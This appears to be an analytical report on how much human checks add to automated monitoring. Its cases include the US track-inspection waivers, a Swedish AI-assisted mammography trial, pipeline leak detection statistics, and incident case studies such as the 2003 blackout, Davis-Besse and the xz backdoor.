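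Mandelli and Wang describe how people also miss connections, because investigators settle on the most obvious symptom, stop at the first plausible cause or fail to find an earlier report of an identical failure. Their software searches past records and leaves a warning open until the analyst has dealt with each of 12 categories of cause. They illustrate it with a case study but do not compare it with an unaided team, so it isn't clear how many more causes analysts would find with it.

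The NRC provides the closest thing to an outside measure, because its inspectors review each plant's records for trends twice a year. The agency strengthened its checks on long-standing problems in 2003 after the failures at the Davis-Besse plant. Under the current procedure, inspectors count it against a plant if they find several trends that the plant's own staff had not. Comparing these cases before and after automation would give some idea of whether plants were losing the ability to spot patterns, but each plant would have only a handful, so researchers would need to combine data from many plants.

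EPRI's suggested performance indicators cover the number of reports automated, the number sampled and the accuracy of the decisions. None covers connections between reports, so a plant could stop finding them and still see its indicators improve. Plants could fix this by recording in the minutes each time a team member links two reports or adds a fact that neither contains, then checking which links led to a repair. Nobody appears to have published such a record. It would also help separate the meetings' value for detecting problems from their possible value as practice for attendees.

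## Field trials that reduced human checks on railways and in breast screening

Operators can find out what human checks add by doing fewer of them and counting how many more problems are missed. US freight railways have been trying this with track inspection since 2018, with permission from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator. Researchers in Sweden tried it with breast screening, in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. People still did checks in both cases, but less often or with fewer readers, so the results don't show what would happen without human review.

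### What the equipment measures and what inspectors look for

Geometry-measuring equipment checks whether the two rails are where they should be. Lasers, cameras and motion sensors, mounted on a special car or an ordinary train, measure five main properties:

- gauge: the distance between the rails;
- crosslevel: the height of one rail compared with the other;
- warp: how quickly the crosslevel changes along the track;
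- alignment: how far a rail strays sideways from its intended line;
- profile: how far a rail dips or rises.

Automated equipment measures track gauge to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), a report to Congress. An inspector on foot with good hand tools can usually measure to within an eighth of an inch (0.125 inches), and an inspector in a vehicle can easily see only larger deviations. Equipment on a heavy train also measures the track under load, when loose rails may sink or spread.

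In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025), twelve senators wrote that inspectors look for 17 kinds of safety problem besides track geometry, including broken ties (the beams that support the rails), missing spikes and obstructions on the line. Inspectors also check switches, joints, drainage, vegetation and ballast (the crushed rock under the track).

The railways reply that many of these problems eventually show up in the track geometry. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report, quotes Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR): "What it is looking at is the ultimate performance." If ties rot or ballast shifts, the rails move and the equipment can measure the movement. This is a good argument for faults that develop slowly, but a much weaker one for a cracked rail, which may break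 before it moves, or for a tree that falls across the line the day after a monthly run.

### From the 2018 tests to the committee's failure

Federal rules require people to inspect most busy main lines twice a week. In September 2018, the FRA let BNSF, a large freight railway, test a different mix of automated and visual inspections on 1,348 miles of track, mostly in Nebraska and Wyoming. BNSF ran an uncrewed geometry car more often and reduced visual inspections in phases, moving to the next phase only if it met set safety measures. Five other large railways later began similar programmes.

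The Federal Railroad Administration told Congress in its 2021 report that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test routes. This is encouraging about the equipment, since extra geometry runs should prevent such derailments. But the statement does not cover derailments from other causes, such as failed joints or washouts, where any harm from fewer visual inspections would probably appear.

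The programmes also tested reduced inspection less thoroughly than their name implies. In its decision letter of 5 December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) notes that several railways never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum. The others reduced them to different frequencies, which makes their results hard to combine.

BNSF went furthest in reducing human checks. In January 2021 the Federal Railroad Administration gave it a five-year exemption from the inspection schedule, which added its 4,635-mile Chicago–Los Angeles route to the trial. According to the agency's *Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2021), a geometry car had to run after every 12 million tons of traffic and at least every four weeks. Each week, a risk model then assigned each segment to human inspection twice a month, once a week or three times a week. BNSF could therefore inspect its worst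 segments more often than the ordinary rules required.

In March 2022 the FRA refused BNSF's request to add more routes because the Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes railways and unions, was studying whether automated inspections could replace some visual ones. The committee had been considering the question since 2019, and its working group met 11 times. In October 2023 the FRA presented its analysis of the tests, concluding that they had demonstrated "potential safety benefits" and that a fuller assessment would need more use of the equipment. The working group decided it could not reach a consensus, and the committee closed the task in March 2024.

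Meanwhile, BNSF had gone to court over the FRA's refusal to expand the waiver. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that the FRA had barely explained the refusal, and in 2024 it ordered the agency to expand the waiver. One of the three judges agreed that the refusal was badly reasoned but objected to ordering the expansion without due regard for the agency's safety expertise. The majority called BNSF's use of the waiver an apparent "unqualified success", but the judges were reviewing the FRA's reasoning and had no evidence comparing derailments under full and reduced inspection.

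### Where 4.54 and 0.01 come from

Supporters of automation often cite BNSF's test results of 4.54 defects found per 100 miles with the technology and 0.01 with manual inspection. *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2023), the first of the two court opinions, attributes both numbers to "observation by BNSF", so they are the company's own figures, which the court repeated without checking. The Associated Press later reported them as the result of two years of testing and said the 4.54 came from the technology combined with reduced visual inspections.

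The opinion refers only to "defects", but the lower figure almost certainly counts geometry defects alone. A rate of 0.01 per 100 miles means one defect in 10,000 miles of inspection. Figures from CSX, another large railway, show how far this is from everything that inspectors find. In April 2026, according to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), CSX's inspectors found 252 defects in 56,989 miles, or about one in 226 miles. None of the 252 was a geometry defect. (BMWED, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, is the union that represents track inspectors.)

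Counting defects per mile also puts visual inspection at a disadvantage. People who inspect a line twice a week cover it almost nine times as often as a monthly geometry car, so if both found the same number of geometry defects in a month, the inspectors' rate per mile would be about a ninth of the car's. This difference in frequency accounts for only a small part of a gap of 454 to 1, so BNSF's equipment probably found many more geometry defects. According to the same court opinion, the FRA found a ratio of 200 to 1 in the test programme.

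How much inspectors add to detection depends on the faults that the equipment misses, as the earlier calculation showed. BNSF's ratio leaves out most of those because it counts only geometry faults, so however high the ratio, it would not show that visual inspection is redundant. The railways were also free to run the equipment without a waiver, and many did. When it proposed making automated runs compulsory, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) found that every railway the rule would cover was already doing them at least as often as the rule would require.

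In the second court opinion, Smith (2024) identified the right comparison as automated inspection with the full number of visual inspections against automated inspection with fewer. The figures of 4.54 and 0.01 compare the equipment with people, so they cannot be used to make this comparison.

### What the railways asked for and what they got

In April 2025, the AAR asked for a waiver for all its members. The FRA granted a stricter version in December and opened it to every US railway, including commuter lines. The table compares the request in *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) with the decision.

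| | Railways' request | FRA decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, normally twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry run | Monthly | Monthly |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours from the test, or 48 if severe | 24 hours from validation, or immediately if severe |
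| If a route exceeds a limit | Full visual inspection after two bad months in a row | Full visual inspection from the next week |

A track's class sets its speed limit. A geometry defect is severe if the speed limit would have to drop by two or more classes for the track to comply with the rules.

A qualified person must review the data from every run, and staff must verify every defect in the field. The time limits start when the reviewer validates the data, so a slow review could leave a defect in place for more than 24 hours, although the FRA requires prompt review. These checks cover the defects that the equipment flags, so only the remaining weekly inspection can find a fault it missed.

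Railways must also report every derailment and file monthly figures, which the FRA is to publish with its own analysis in docket FRA-2025-0059. The waiver forbids railways from imposing a temporary speed restriction just before a geometry run, so that fewer conditions count as defects, and then removing it without repairing anything.

A more basic weakness of the 2.0 and 0.1 limits is that they count only geometry defects found by the equipment. A route could stay within both limits even if its ties and joints deteriorated because people inspected them less often. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of the defects that visual inspectors found. Under the new waiver, railways must report those defects, but a rise in them does not automatically restore the second weekly inspection.

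Averaging can hide problems too. CSX put all 40 of its *subdivisions*, or sections of line, into one reporting group. If they were equally long and 39 had one defect per 100 miles, the last could have 41 and the group's average would still meet the limit of 2.0.

### The case for fewer inspections and the case against

The railways mainly claim that frequent automated runs let them repair track before it becomes dangerous. Gordon reports that routes in the pilot programmes had 3.08 geometry defects per 100 miles beforehand and 0.24 over the life of the programmes, a fall of 92%. Extra geometry runs followed by repairs are a plausible cause, but the fall is not evidence that fewer visual inspections helped. The pilot routes also started with fewer defects than the national average of 5.91 per 100 miles, so railways may get different results on worse track.

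Railways also expect fewer inspectors to be hurt on the tracks and less disruption to trains. Norfolk Southern told the FRA that during its 18-month test, conditions that the equipment cannot detect also improved because inspectors had more time for them. If that is right, inspectors could find more faults when they do fewer routine inspections. This is the railways' most relevant argument, but testing it requires a comparison with similar routes where inspectors kept to the old schedule.

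The twelve senators argued in July 2025 that the AAR had not explained how checking up to 75% less often for faults the equipment cannot detect would reduce derailments. They also objected to leaving a known defect in place for up to three days while trains carried passengers or dangerous chemicals over it. They wanted the FRA to require automated inspection without relaxing the visual inspection schedule. They cited the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated a fatal 2021 derailment in Montana and warned against using automated inspections to replace a person physically examining the track. The FRA met some of these objections by halving visual inspections instead of cutting them by three quarters, and by shortening the time allowed for repairs.

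BMWED supports more automated runs but opposes fewer visual inspections. It argues that inspectors who see the same track twice a week come to know it well, and can notice that something is wrong before they know what it is. SMART-TD, another rail union, argues that nothing had prevented the railways from using more automation, so the waiver's real purpose must be to reduce labour (Lassen, 2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*). Saving labour is a legitimate aim, but it requires the railways to show that reducing visual inspections is safe, not just that the equipment works.

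The disagreement depends heavily on how fast faults grow. Suppose that inspections are T days apart and that each has a probability h of catching a given fault. If the fault appears at a random time, it stays in the track for an average of

T × (1/h − 1/2)

days. With h = 0.5, that is about 5 days when people inspect twice a week, 10.5 days when they inspect weekly and 23 days when they inspect twice a month. Gordon argues that conditions the equipment cannot detect develop slowly, and if so, an extra 5 days should rarely matter. Floods and fallen trees are different. Railways already make special inspections after storms, which would catch many of these, but not a blocked drain that causes a washout in ordinary rain.

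Better software could also take over some of the inspectors' work. BNSF has a camera system that checks more than track geometry. Murphy (2026) reports that it photographed 165,000 miles of track in a year and found 1,900 defects, or a little over one per 100 miles. The waiver lets railways submit data from such systems but does not require them to use any. A camera that reliably found broken ties and missing spikes would weaken the case for a second weekly inspection much more than more accurate gauge measurement would.

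### Results from the first months

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026 and BNSF followed on its southern routes on 5 April, according to BMWED. CSX's start date was 1 July and BNSF's northern routes were due to follow on 5 July. By then the waiver would cover nearly a third of the track miles of the largest US railways.

Before starting, each railway had to submit a month of records. These are useful because people were still inspecting at the normal frequency. The counts are BMWED's, from the railways' submissions:

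| | Defects the equipment found | Geometry defects inspectors found | All defects inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 719 | 156 | 7,142 |
| Union Pacific | 35 | 16 | 645 |
| CSX | 60 | 0 | 252 |

The equipment found more geometry defects than inspectors did on all three railways, but the ratios on BNSF and Union Pacific were about 5 to 1 and 2 to 1, far below 200 to 1. Geometry defects made up only about 2% of what inspectors found on those two railways. These records suggest that automated inspection overlaps with what inspectors find even less than BMWED's often-stated figure implies, which is that it can detect only 26% of track defects.

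At CSX, inspectors could not confirm 33% of the equipment's flags. Some were presumably measurement errors, but others may have been real faults that appear only under the weight of a train, so an unconfirmed flag was not necessarily a false alarm.

The first monthly reports after the change showed a similar pattern. In its letter to Congress, *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), the union BMWED counted about 3,573 defects found by people and 454 found by the equipment on BNSF and Union Pacific. The first-month figures on the union's website, for BNSF's southern routes and Union Pacific, total only about 3,170 and 247. By either count, people found several times as many defects as the equipment.

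BMWED treats this as evidence against the waiver, but its argument has the same flaw as the railways' 200 to 1 figure. Inspectors found those defects while working to the reduced schedule, so the count shows that inspection is useful but not that a second inspection each week would be. On Union Pacific, inspectors found about 610 defects in the first month, down from 645 the month before. This is roughly what one would expect if fewer inspections caught the same faults a few days later. The important question is whether any fault became dangerous before it was caught.

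Coverage was incomplete at first. BNSF reported more than 1,000 miles without an automated run, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. Three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for severe defects, so they should have gone back to two visual inspections a week.

In September, Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reported no track-caused derailments on its waiver routes since the waiver began. BMWED had counted three derailments there in just over a month. Both can be right if track defects did not cause those three. The equipment had found more than 200 geometry defects, five times as many as visual inspection alone. Union Pacific added that 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes needed only routine maintenance, which is a fair reason not to treat every defect as equally dangerous. The other 4% matter most for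 safety, and the company did not state how many of those the equipment would also have caught.

Five months without a track-caused derailment is weak evidence that the risk has not risen. A group of routes that normally had one such derailment a year would go five months without one about 66% of the time, and would still do so about 43% of the time if the risk doubled.

It is also unclear how much inspection has fallen. BMWED says it has confirmation that Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to once a week on the routes where the waiver was in force. Union Pacific says it continues to inspect more than the waiver requires. Its good record is weaker evidence about reduced inspection the more of these extra inspections it does. The FRA makes the same point in its decision letter about any railway that does not use the permission to inspect less.

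Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on a line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, where trains derailed on 11 August and 23 October. But the company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). If so, the line's derailment record would not be evidence for or against reduced inspection, even if it had gone a year without a derailment.

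### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI risk score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each examination. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in higher-risk images.

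| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

An *interval cancer* is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Sensitivity* here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported interim results in which radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, about 61,000 compared with 110,000 in the other group. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

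The gain in sensitivity is real, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Most of the difference must come from cancers that the AI procedure found early and that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only finding the first kind can help the patient.

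Interval cancers are a better measure of harmful misses. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had planned to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore suggests that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, though it does not establish that they miss fewer.

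The Swedish trial also doesn't show how much the second reader helped detection. The researchers added the AI and removed most of the second readings at the same time, so any benefit from the AI could have offset any harm from removing readers. To measure the second reader's effect, they would have needed a third group in which two people read every image with the AI's help. Swedish hospitals can decide whether to replace the old procedure with the new one without this kind of information, but US railways need it because they already have the automation and are deciding only whether to keep the inspections.

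The trial has an advantage over the laboratory experiments described earlier because its readers worked at the real base rate, about one cancer in every 150 to 200 women. They also knew the AI's score, so the results include any automation bias or low-prevalence effect. But the readers worked in one country with one AI system, and most were experienced. The trial did not test whether they would read as well without AI after years of using it, a concern that studies of colonoscopy have since made more pressing.

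### What a waiver and a randomised trial can establish

Random assignment made the two groups of women alike, apart from chance differences, so the Swedish researchers could attribute the difference in results to the procedure. The FRA cannot do the same with its waiver data, because railways choose which routes to include and may reasonably choose their best track. Weather, traffic and maintenance budgets also change from year to year, so comparing results with the previous year's is not a good substitute for having a control group.

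The waiver's safety rules make the comparison even harder. When a route's geometry gets worse, it goes back to full inspection. This sensibly protects the public, but the worst routes then spend less time on the reduced schedule, which makes the schedule look safer than it is. A trial would also allow routes to return to full inspection, but would keep counting each one in its originally assigned group.

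The waiver's monthly reports can still show a regulator whether railways test every mile, how quickly they act on defects and how many flags inspectors confirm. A sudden run of derailments from faults that people used to catch would be a good reason to end the waiver, even without a control group. The waiver lasts five years and covers far more track than a first trial probably would, so it may reveal problems that a smaller, shorter study would miss.

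The FRA could get better evidence by randomly assigning subdivisions to one or two visual inspections a week, with monthly automated runs on all of them. Derailments would be a poor main outcome. The trial would need about 950 track-caused derailments across the two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 20% increase, and the whole country had 382 in 2020. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take only about 75, but few regulators would want to wait for that many derailments.

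A better outcome measure would be the number of serious defects that remain in the track. FRA inspectors could visit both groups equally often, without knowing which schedule each was on, and count the serious defects that the railway's own staff had not yet found. Inspectors on BNSF's southern routes reported 2,560 defects in a month, so a trial could produce useful results within about a year. However, the FRA would need to include many separate subdivisions because defects cluster on poor track. The count would also include faults that geometry equipment cannot detect, which the limits of 2.0 and 0.1 leave out.

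### What carries over from medicine to infrastructure

The Swedish result applies best where the person and the software examine the same data. An engineer who reads the same pump trends as a monitor is much like a second radiologist, and a plant could sensibly test using one reader for low-risk reports and two for high-risk ones. But a track inspector sees ties, drains and bolts that the geometry car does not measure. Removing that inspector takes away a source of information as well as a second opinion, and the Swedish trial did not remove any source of information.

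Screening programmes also learn about their misses more reliably than railways do. A woman whose cancer was missed will usually develop symptoms, and doctors can then check whether the tumour was visible in her earlier images. Routine maintenance may remove a missed track fault before anyone records it, or the fault may cause a derailment that destroys the evidence.

Harm is also spread less evenly across derailments than across missed cancers. A missed cancer harms one patient, so an average over 106,000 women is a reasonable guide to the total harm. But one derailment of a train carrying toxic chemicals can do more damage than hundreds of minor ones, and a trial that finds the same average number of derailments in both groups could easily include none that severe.

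## Incident records of what people and monitors noticed

Incident records include rare disasters that field trials are too small to capture. Some records also identify who or what noticed the problem first, but they don't show whether it would soon have been found anyway. For example, if a farmer smells oil ten minutes before the software would have raised an alarm, the record credits only the farmer.

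### Who finds pipeline leaks

The most detailed US figures are more than a decade old. In *Leak Detection Study*, a report for the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) reviewed operators' reports of 197 spills of oil and other hazardous liquids along pipeline routes between January 2010 and July 2012. They looked separately at the 28 spills that came from the pipe itself and exceeded the average of 29,230 gallons.

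| First to identify the leak | All 197 spills | 28 large spills |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room software | 23 (12%) | 11 (39%) |
| Controllers | 10 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| Company field staff, contractors and patrols | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public and emergency services | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Whoever damaged the pipe | 11 (6%) | 0 |
| Pressure test or other | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Not recorded | 32 (16%) | 0 |

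In a joint response, two US industry associations, API/AOPL (2012), contrasted the 39% with the 12% and objected that operators never have to state who identified the smallest spills. Both percentages are right, and they differ because software finds big leaks more easily. A big leak lowers the pressure and creates a measurable difference between the amount of oil entering and leaving the pipeline, while a small leak can fall within the flow meters' normal error. The software did best on the 28 large spills, which accounted for about 69% of all the liquid lost. Even so, people outside the control room were first to identify 15 of the 28.

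These reports also allow a rough estimate of d, the monitor's detection rate, for large leaks. Leak-detection software, which calculates from flow and pressure whether liquid is missing, was working in 16 of the 28 cases and helped to detect 7 of those, or 44%, with a 95% range of about 20% to 70%. The control system's ordinary readings helped in 19 of the 28. The control room was first to identify only 13 leaks, so in at least six cases the readings helped but somebody elsewhere identified the leak first. Shaw and colleagues noticed that in several of the larger spills, procedures may have let controllers ignore alarms, restart pumps or open a valve.

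Newer figures come from Concawe, a European oil industry body that has collected them since 1971. Cech, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines*, report that outsiders were first to detect 51% of underground leaks over the whole period, and automatic systems 15%. In the last ten years the automatic share was 24%. The moving average of that share rose to almost 30% by 2016 and has since fallen to about 20%, which Cech and colleagues attribute to smaller leaks. A falling automatic share can therefore be a sign that pipelines are getting safer. The European survey normally leaves out spills below one cubic metre (264 gallons), while US operators report spills from five gallons, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures which continent has the better monitors.

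Most of the people in these counts lived near the pipeline, worked on it or had just hit it with a digger, and were not reviewing anything. They saw or smelled the oil, which is different evidence from what the software uses. The counts therefore support patrols and a well-known emergency number more than weekly meetings about sensor data.

Concawe's figures on theft are more relevant to scheduled review. Thieves drill into pipelines to siphon off fuel, and the published percentages imply that operators recorded how they discovered 26 such cases in 2023 and 2024. Routine surveillance detected 7, outsiders 7, automatic systems 5, inspection tools inside the pipe 5 and operational monitoring 2. Cech and colleagues warn against drawing statistical conclusions from so few cases, but people on routine patrols do sometimes find tampering before the software does.

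### Who finds computer intrusions

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025. Victims were the first to detect 52% of them, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders alerted victims to 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, attackers announced 44% of the break-ins, because they have to contact victims to demand a ransom.

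The 52% figure combines automated alerts with people's own searches, so it doesn't measure what human investigators add. It also covers only Mandiant's cases. Companies are more likely to call in outside investigators after a serious intrusion than after one their software blocked within a minute, so the figure probably understates how often victims detect attacks themselves.

Mandiant's figures on timing are more useful for judging scheduled review. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for both espionage and North Koreans working undercover as IT staff. Analysts who hunt for intruders every week would have many chances to catch a spy who stays for four months, if they have data to examine. But spies often hide in network devices that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Intruders who used one stealthy tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of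 393 days, and organizations commonly delete activity logs after 90 days, so a hunter who finds such an intruder may never learn how they got in.

Other attacks move too fast for scheduled review. One criminal group often breaks in and then hands its access to another, and the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because the second group may already be inside. This is sensible for each alert, but it gives analysts many more urgent alerts to handle.

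### Marshall and two later oil spills

Counts like these do not show why nobody noticed a problem sooner, but accident investigations often do. The remedy depends on whether people and software failed to detect a sign, people detected it but misread it, or they understood it and still did not act.

On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline split open near Marshall, Michigan, while controllers in Canada were shutting it down for a planned stop. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2012 accident report, they soon received alarms, which staff blamed on *column separation*, a pocket of vapour in the pipe that can look like missing oil. They restarted the pipeline twice the next morning. Much more oil went in than came out and further leak alarms sounded, but staff still blamed column separation. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons spilled.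 More than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company employee phoned the control room to report oil on the ground.

The monitor had detected the leak, but people misread the alarms and dismissed them. They also failed to follow a company rule to shut down if they could not resolve such signs within ten minutes. The board found that they gave more weight to a leak-software analyst's mistaken interpretation than to plainer evidence, such as zero pressure. Having several people involved did not help, because the others deferred to the analyst.

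Shaw and colleagues, who relied on operators' own reports, record that the control system did not detect the same spill and that the leak software was not functional. Their counts therefore treat the spill as a software miss, whereas accident investigators saw it largely as human error.

A weekly review might have helped in the five years before the spill, though it could not have helped during those 17 hours. An inspection tool had found crack-like defects in that stretch of pipe in 2005, and Enbridge had not repaired them. PHMSA (2019) identified the spill as the most notable of the accidents that led to a new set of pipeline safety rules.

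Controllers elsewhere have since made similar mistakes. NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* describes a leak off Huntington Beach, California, in October 2021. The first alarm came at 4:10 pm. Over the next 13 hours, controllers shut down and restarted the pipeline seven times while they tried to explain the alarms. The final shutdown came at 6:04 am. Staff at first assumed the alarms were false, according to Courthouse News. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls for California Shipping Fix After 2021 Oil Spill* quotes the board's view that following company procedures at the first alarm would have greatly reduced the spill.

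In November 2023, a pipeline in the Gulf of Mexico released about 1.1 million gallons of oil, more than at Marshall. The trade magazine *Offshore* reports that a controller and a supervisor both doubted readings that showed pressure changes and a mismatch in oil flow, and decided to keep the pipeline running. The supervisor served as a second reviewer but had the same readings as the controller. *NTSB says company failed to shut down oil pipeline* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that the pipeline ran for nearly 13 hours after the first signs of the leak. PHMSA later faulted the company for lacking proper emergency procedures (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

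Controllers can reasonably doubt a leak alarm, because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, abnormal pressure or a gap in the flow often has other causes. But they also have to weigh how bad each mistake would be, and the break-even formula for automating condition reports works here too. If leaving a real leak running is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, controllers should shut down whenever the chance of a leak is above about 1%, so even an alarm that is false 49 times out of 50 would justify a shutdown. In all three spills, a firm rule to shut down and stay shut down until somebody had independent evidence that the pipe was intact would probably have helped more than another person to interpret the alarms.

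### The 2003 blackout

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power on 14 August 2003. In its 2004 final report, the joint US-Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. Soon after 2:14 pm, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working without warning to the operators. Readings still reached the control room, but operators relied on alarms to know where to look.

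Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three major power lines sagged into trees and switched off. Neighbouring utilities phoned about problems on the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms and were slow to believe them. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. When the operators realised the alarms were still not working, they had little more than 20 minutes before another line failed at 4:05 pm. Nobody cut demand around Cleveland and Akron before then, though the task force judged that a cut of about 1,500 megawatts could have prevented the wider blackout.

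All three kinds of failure occurred here. The software detected nothing, the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy, and they did not cut demand once they understood that it was not. The second failure is a clear example of automation bias, because the operators relied on the lack of alarms despite phone calls that pointed to a problem.

The organisation that coordinated the region's grid should have provided a second check, but its own analysis software was out of use for most of the afternoon. This was partly because an analyst had turned off the automatic updates to fix a data problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

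Less than two hours passed between the alarm failure and the point of no return, so even a daily review would have been too infrequent to help. A person would have had to test the alarms about once an hour. Software can do this better by sending a test signal every few seconds and sounding a separate warning if no reply comes. An operator who regularly checked the main line readings, whether or not an alarm had sounded, could also have spotted the first dead line an hour before the collapse.

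### Davis-Besse

Another FirstEnergy company ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle in the reactor's steel lid found a hole in the lid about the size of an American football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure alone, still kept the coolant in.

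Fixed limits gave no warning, because the plant had to shut down only if it lost more than one gallon of coolant a minute from unknown places, and the measured loss was well below that. But staff had plenty of signs. During the refuelling outage in 2000, they saw rust-coloured deposits on the lid and wrote a condition report. Boric acid fouled the air coolers in the reactor building. Fine rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors so quickly that by late 2001 workers were changing them every day or two.

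Staff wrongly blamed the deposits on joints above the lid, which had leaked before. Managers made the mistake worse by repeatedly postponing cutting openings that would have let workers inspect and clean the whole lid, and by restarting the reactor in 2000 with deposits still on the lid. The NRC's own task force on the case also criticised the agency for not following up on what it knew.

This case is the strongest evidence against relying on scheduled review, because the plant already had a corrective action programme and the evidence went into it. A better review might still have worked if reviewers had considered the lid, the coolers and the filters together and asked where the iron in the filters was coming from, since boric acid contains none. But they would also have needed the authority to keep the plant shut until they had an answer. A physical inspection eventually revealed the damage,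 after the NRC had pressed plants of this type to look for cracked nozzles. Davis-Besse's operator had persuaded the agency to let the inspection wait until February 2002, about six weeks longer than the agency wanted.

### The xz backdoor

In early 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was running speed tests on a Linux computer when he noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power. Each took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered an odd error message from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. He traced both to xz, a widely used program for compressing data. On 29 March, he wrote to a public security mailing list that somebody had planted a backdoor in xz, which would have let an attacker into computers that used the affected login software. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the main stable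 ones.

Whoever planted the backdoor in xz used the name Jia Tan and had spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. Jia Tan had also persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, to accept a change that disabled a feature the backdoor relied on. This made the tests less likely to expose the backdoor. Other engineers noticed the memory errors before Freund did and asked Jia Tan about them. Jia Tan then released a new version that hid the errors. The engineers had noticed a real sign of the backdoor, but they misread it because the attacker was the one explaining it.

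Scheduled review probably would not have found the backdoor if reviewers had read the code in the usual place, the public record of code changes. Jia Tan put the instructions that activated the backdoor only in the packages that people download, and disguised the rest of it as test data. Software that compared each package with the public code would have shown the difference, though packages often differ from the public code for innocent reasons.

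Freund's discovery is good evidence that an expert can notice something no monitor was looking for. It is weaker evidence for manual review, because Freund was doing other work at the time and later said that finding the backdoor had required many coincidences. Nobody knows how many engineers had a slow login that month and ignored it, or how many backdoors remain undetected.

### How the records mislead

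Successes often leave no record. Pipeline Technology Journal's *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways* makes this point about 1,976 US gas pipeline incidents from 2010 to 2024. An incident entered the database only if a person or monitor detected it and it then crossed a reporting threshold.

Suppose 100 leaks occur and software catches 60 of them so early that they stay below the reporting threshold. If it also catches 8 of the other 40, the database will show that it caught 20% of leaks, when it caught 68%. This distortion is probably small for US oil pipelines, where operators report spills as small as five gallons, and larger for gas. In 2012 a gas leak that hurt nobody usually counted only if it caused at least $50,000 of damage or released at least three million cubic feet. The records also leave out leaks that people prevent. If an engineer finds a corroded section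 and has it replaced before it leaks, there is no leak to include in a table of who found leaks.

Missing entries and changing reporting criteria make the records harder to interpret. InsideClimate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology* found that 803 of the 1,763 US oil spills on record from 2002 to July 2012 had no entry for how they were detected. PHMSA's *Pipeline Incident Flagged Files* says that reporting criteria have changed substantially over the years, so a trend may reflect changes in reporting as much as changes in the pipelines.

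Counts of who noticed a fault first also credit monitors with easy faults that people would have found soon afterwards, such as a pipeline rupture that spills 100,000 gallons. Software finds these faults sooner, which is valuable, but the counts don't show how much sooner. They likewise credit people with leaks that the software would have caught an hour later.

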